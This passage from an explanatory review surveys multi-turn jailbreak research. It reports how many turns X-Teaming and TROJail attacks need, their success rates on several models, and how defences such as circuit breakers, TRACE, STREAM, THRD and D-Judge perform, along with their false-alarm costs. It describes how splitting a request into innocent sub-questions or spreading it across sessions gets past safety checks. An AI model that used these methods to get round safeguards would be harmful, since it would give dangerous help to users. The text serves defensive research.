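where ε is a small permitted loss. In one five-turn example, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 and the last two together scored 5. With no loss permitted, the horizon is two, or 40% of the conversation.

On average, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming needed 51% of their messages. TROJail, which uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, gave similar results. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 73% and 68%. A two-turn attack needs either one or both of its messages, so these averages mean that 54% and 64% of the attacks worked with the last message alone.

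Half of a five-turn conversation is still two or three messages, so many of these attacks did need some earlier context. The method also tends to favour short horizons, because replies vary from run to run and testing several lengths gives a shortened attack several chances to succeed by luck. Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeated replays as a remedy. They also stress that the dropped turns may have helped the attacker find the later messages, even if those messages work without them.

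That distinction matters less for pre-written splitting, where the attacker isn't searching during the conversation. A final request to combine and reverse earlier answers can't work without those answers. The two-turn result therefore doesn't mean that half of Zhou and colleagues' conversations would have worked with only their last question. Checking this would require replaying the conversations, which Zhou and colleagues withheld.

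The experiment does weaken their suggestion that longer conversations are more dangerous, because it shows that earlier turns can hinder an attack. When a five-turn X-Teaming attack had failed, Wei, Lee and Erichson allowed it up to five more turns. Continuing the whole conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average. Going back to the best point in the conversation and keeping only the messages needed to reach it raised the rate by 17.4 points.

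### Success rates on newer models

The same study reports attack success rates for six models on 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o was the judge, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as a success. The last column shows the rates when the attack continues from the shortened history for up to five more turns. ActorBreaker is another automated multi-turn attack.

| Model | X-Teaming, five turns | ActorBreaker, five turns | X-Teaming, with up to five more turns |
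|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% | 33.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% | 95.6% |

The same attack, scored by the same judge, succeeded about one-sixth as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against the older Llama-3.3-70B. Recent models have not all improved this much, and the low success rates depend on stopping the attack early. With the extra turns, X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna on about a third of the requests.

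Both attacks adapt their messages to the target's replies, so these figures don't measure how well Zhou and colleagues' pre-written questions work. Fixed plans did worse than adaptive ones in Li and colleagues' tests, and splitting a request into pre-written questions would probably score lower on these models too. But it takes much less effort, since an attacker can prepare the questions once and send them to any model.

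## Defences that read the whole conversation

Zhou and colleagues propose two defences. Developers could include multi-turn dialogues in both stages of safety training, so that a model learns to refuse a series of harmful questions as well as a single one. They could also improve the model's understanding of context, so that it detects when apparently unrelated questions serve one purpose.

Zhou and colleagues make the second proposal because they have doubts about the first. A skilled attacker can split a request into sub-questions that have almost nothing in common, and they expect models to have trouble learning to catch these, partly because training also rewards following instructions from turn to turn. They write that people can easily guess that two unrelated questions point to a harmful aim, but that language models can't. They cite no test of this and tried neither proposal, though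 other researchers have since tried versions of both.

### Why single-turn defences carry over badly

A "circuit breaker" is a defence that changes a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which the model converts text as it processes it. For a piece of harmful text, let r be the original model's list and r′ the list in the model under training. Training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′)),

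where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Pushing r′ to a right angle disrupts the model's ability to produce the harmful text. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to what they were.

In its developers' tests of this method, single-message attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran automated Crescendo attacks on a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and 54.2% of the runs succeeded. The gap is very large but only approximate, because the figures come from different teams and the automated judge's verdicts did not always match the 2025 study's definition of success. The circuit-breaker model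 did only slightly better than the ordinary one.

To find out why, they carried out five successful attacks by hand. They also trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's internal representations. It was 99.9% accurate on single exchanges. They then applied it to the final harmful reply of each Crescendo conversation, varying how many of the earlier turns the model could see. The classifier tended to mark fewer words of the same reply as harmful when the model saw more turns. The earlier conversation had made the model represent the reply more like harmless text, so the circuit breaker had little to react to.

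Pasting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same result. The accumulated text seems to matter more than the division into turns, which fits what Ha and colleagues found when they converted conversations into single messages. However, five conversations with one small model are limited evidence.

Defences that examine each message separately have a similar gap. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, which has a model analyse a request before answering it. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE stopped every attempt by AutoDAN, a single-message attack. But when the researchers applied SAGE turn by turn against X-Teaming, 86% of the attacks on HarmBench requests still succeeded.

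### Training on whole conversations

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of Zhou and colleagues' first proposal. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained two open models on equal numbers of multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations, and compared several training methods on the same data. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of XSTest prompts that the model refused. These prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

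| Training method | Safe replies, average of five attack sets | Safe replies to human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| Preference training | 69.4% | 46.7% | 10.4% |
| Assess, decide, reply (reward from a rule) | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Assess, decide, reply (reward from a classifier) | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |

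Supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn data is close to what Zhou and colleagues had in mind. It helped, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked on one model. On the other, Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of safe replies only from 46% to 60%.

The last two rows show two versions of the team's own method. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the answer. In the rule version, the model earns a reward of 1 for a training conversation if its final decision is correct and an answer follows it, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In the other version, a classifier grades the reply, and the model may also steer the user towards something safe.

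Both versions are much safer than the untrained model, but they refuse about twice as many harmless prompts. On a second set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 30% to between 50% and 54%. Human-written attacks still worked 29% to 42% of the time.

These tests used attack messages fixed in advance, so an attacker who reworded refused messages might do better. This matters less for judging a defence against Zhou and colleagues' attack, because their questions are fixed too. But Zhou and colleagues withheld their questions, so none of the later teams could test a defence on those exact ones.

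A further result, relevant to the second proposal of better understanding of context, was that having the model spell out the user's intent was of little use unless it also had to make a decision. When the researchers kept the written assessment but removed the explicit decision, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below the untrained model's level. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less, though the model refused more harmless requests.

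#### Intermediate turns and sensitive subjects

Training can also target the turns before the last one. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, built preference data to train a model to respond more safely at both the final turn and the intermediate turns an attack depends on. This made Qwen2.5-7B much harder to attack, but most of the gain remained when they left out the intermediate turns, with average attack success rising only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

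*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) also has the model reason before it replies, but avoids most of the drawbacks for ordinary users. The model first looks for eleven signs of manipulation, one of which is splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with caution at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. Training penalises a score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high.

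They ran seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 harmful requests kept out of training. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The two attacks not used in training succeeded 19% and 20% of the time. The model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on two over-refusal tests, compared with 93.0% before. The next-safest defence in the comparison, STAIR, let through 31.4% of attacks and fully answered only 53.1% of the harmless prompts.

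The training data may explain why TRACE refuses so few harmless prompts. Both teams included harmless conversations, but Miah and colleagues added 600 on sensitive subjects, so their model was trained on many examples of normal answers to worrying topics. *SHALLOWDEFEND* took its harmless conversations from a general collection.

TRACE makes replies slower and more expensive because the model writes an average of 251 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew the eleven signs could try to avoid them. All three teams trained open models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how much these defences would help the largest commercial models.

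### Checkers outside the model

A separate checker avoids the need to retrain the chat model, which a company may not want to do every time attackers find a new method and its customers can't do at all. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STREAM, a small language model that reads the dialogue and, if it detects a harmful aim, attaches a warning to the user's latest message, leaving the response to the chat model. Kuo and colleagues trained STREAM on 2,177 dialogues in which people had labelled each turn for harmful intent and severity.

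With STREAM in front of GPT-4.1, Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, and another attack, ActorAttack, fell from 62% to 14%. X-Teaming still succeeded 90% of the time, down from 100%. The same small model had almost no effect without training on the labelled dialogues, so that training helped. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, which suggests that the checker sometimes attached warnings to exam questions. The study did not test for over-refusal.

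#### Keeping a running score

THRD needs no training. It adds four components to an existing model. One rates the latest message for risk, from 1 to 5. A second looks for escalation across the conversation, and a third checks whether the model's last reply could help someone cause harm. The fourth combines their findings into a score:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω,

where R is the rating of the latest message and Ω is the warning signal from the earlier conversation. If R is 1, the history counts in full, and if R is 5, it doesn't count at all, because the message is alarming enough by itself. This suits split questions, where each message looks mild.

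THRD answers normally if the score is 2 or less, answers with restrictions if it is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses above that. Suppose the latest message has R = 2. If the history gives no warning (Ω = 0), the score is 2 and THRD answers normally. If Ω is also 2, the score is 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and THRD restricts its answer. THRD also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns, which would turn this restricted answer into a refusal.

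A defence that reads the whole conversation cut attack success from between 73% and 100% to between 0.2% and 4.0% across two open models and two multi-turn attacks. Much of this reduction came from reading the history. In one test, removing the component that looks for escalation raised attack success from 1.6% to 26%. With the defence, XSTest refusals rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model.

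The other drawbacks are larger. The checks take about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, which most people would find too slow for a chat. Once THRD refuses a message, it also refuses every later message in that session. Its developers chose this to stop attackers from rephrasing and trying again, but they acknowledge that it may be too strict for general use. XSTest can't measure the effect of these later refusals because each of its tests is a single prompt.

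TurnGate, another 2026 defence, learns whether to pass or block the conversation at each turn. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that rewarding each decision during training only for its immediate result worked almost as well as also counting rewards from later turns. This suggests that a checker can be trained without those later rewards, even if it needs to read a long conversation.

#### When more context does not help

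Reading the whole conversation does not guarantee that a defence works well. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several defences of GPT-4o against five multi-turn attacks. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Two detectors that track risk across turns reduced this only to 50.2% and 54.2%, while three safety classifiers that judge each turn separately reduced it to between 40.4% and 48.1%.

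Miah and colleagues also tested NBF, one of the two multi-turn detectors. With NBF in place, attack success ranged from 7.5% to 87.4% depending on the attack. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch another. A detector that does well against Crescendo, for example, might still miss a set of loosely related sub-questions.

### Misleading the attacker

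Many automated attackers use a judge model to score each reply, then choose the next message based on the score. D-Judge rewrites the chat model's replies to get higher harm scores from that judge without changing their meaning. The misleading scores may cause the attacker to stop early or continue a line of questions that isn't working. Average attack success on GPT-4o fell to 8.6%. The X-Teaming attack succeeded 17% of the time, or 31% if it continued after its judge had given the top score.

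D-Judge would probably do little against Zhou and colleagues' attack, because pre-written sub-questions need no feedback from the defended model. Gong and colleagues write that D-Judge is unlikely to remain effective if attackers prepare their messages on other models and don't rely on such feedback. The rewriting also affects the replies other users get. The average score on a general test of conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though that test uses a language model as judge and D-Judge is designed to influence such judges.

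### False alarms

Almost all conversations with a chat model are harmless, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a checker catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 105 false alarms for each attack it caught.

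To get down to one false alarm for each correct one, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless conversations. The usual tests are far too small to show whether a checker is that accurate. The version of XSTest that Miah and colleagues used has 250 harmless prompts, and a checker that flagged none of them could still have a true error rate of about 1% on similar prompts. But XSTest prompts are chosen to be confusing, so a checker that wrongly flags 12% of them would probably flag a far smaller share of everyday conversations.

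Real conversations can also be harder than test data. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that uses a model's gradients, which show what parameter changes would make the model more likely to answer a message with "Sure". For harmful messages, the gradients of certain parameters tend to point in a similar direction, and the detector measures how closely a new message's gradients match it. To cover a conversation, they scored groups of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

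They first compared human-written attacks with 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 98% of the time. With 2,000 harmless conversations from real chat logs, the figure fell to 76%. The cut-off that had worked on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

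The detector worked best on the real conversations when it scored messages one at a time, and adding more history made it worse. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. The detector also scored successful Crescendo attacks no higher than ordinary conversations. This doesn't contradict the THRD result, because THRD's history component uses a language model to look for escalation, while the gradient detector only measures how closely the combined text resembles known harmful requests.

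How much a false alarm matters depends on what the defence does after raising it. STREAM passes a warning to the chat model, which can still answer. A defence that locks the session after any refusal would lock about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations if each turn had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused.

A company could instead send flagged conversations to a second, slower checker. In the hypothetical example, if the second checker had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a novelist's questions about poisons could easily confuse both checkers.

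### Requests split across sessions

A safety check can cover one turn, one session, or several linked sessions. Zhou and colleagues' attack happens entirely within one session, including the last turn, which combines the earlier answers. A checker that reads the whole session therefore has all the evidence, even if it fails to recognise the pattern.

That changes if the attacker starts a new session for each sub-question. In the museum example, the visitor would ask about towers, lions, bells and masts in four separate conversations. The conversation about lions could be word for word the same as one with a visitor who simply likes lions. A checker that reads only that session cannot distinguish the two visitors, however accurate it is.

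Splitting the attack across sessions makes it harder, because the model can't combine or reverse answers that are no longer in its context. The attacker can paste the earlier answers into a final session, but then a checker can read all of them in one place. Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-message test suggests that such pasted text can influence a model much as a real conversation does. The attacker can also combine the answers herself, which is easy with four digits but may take expertise if the answers are parts of a technical procedure. Session-level checks are therefore still useful against attackers who need the model to combine the answers.

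To catch the others, a company would have to link sessions, most simply by account. A checker could then see that one visitor had asked for all four numbers, even on different days. Linking by account would not catch someone who used four accounts, unless the company also matched payment details or devices.

Linking checks across sessions would reduce users' privacy. People ask chat models about their health, marriages and legal problems, and they may start a new session to keep one subject separate from another. Linked checks would require the company to keep those conversations, or some record of them, and analyse them together. The checks would also combine questions from people who share an account.

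Storing only a short risk summary of each session would expose less of what the user said. But a question about lions carries no risk by itself, so its summary would probably omit the fact that matters later. Linking more sessions also makes false alarms more likely, because over several months many people will happen to ask about every part of something dangerous. For example, someone writing a guidebook to the museum might well ask about the towers, the lions, the bells and the masts.
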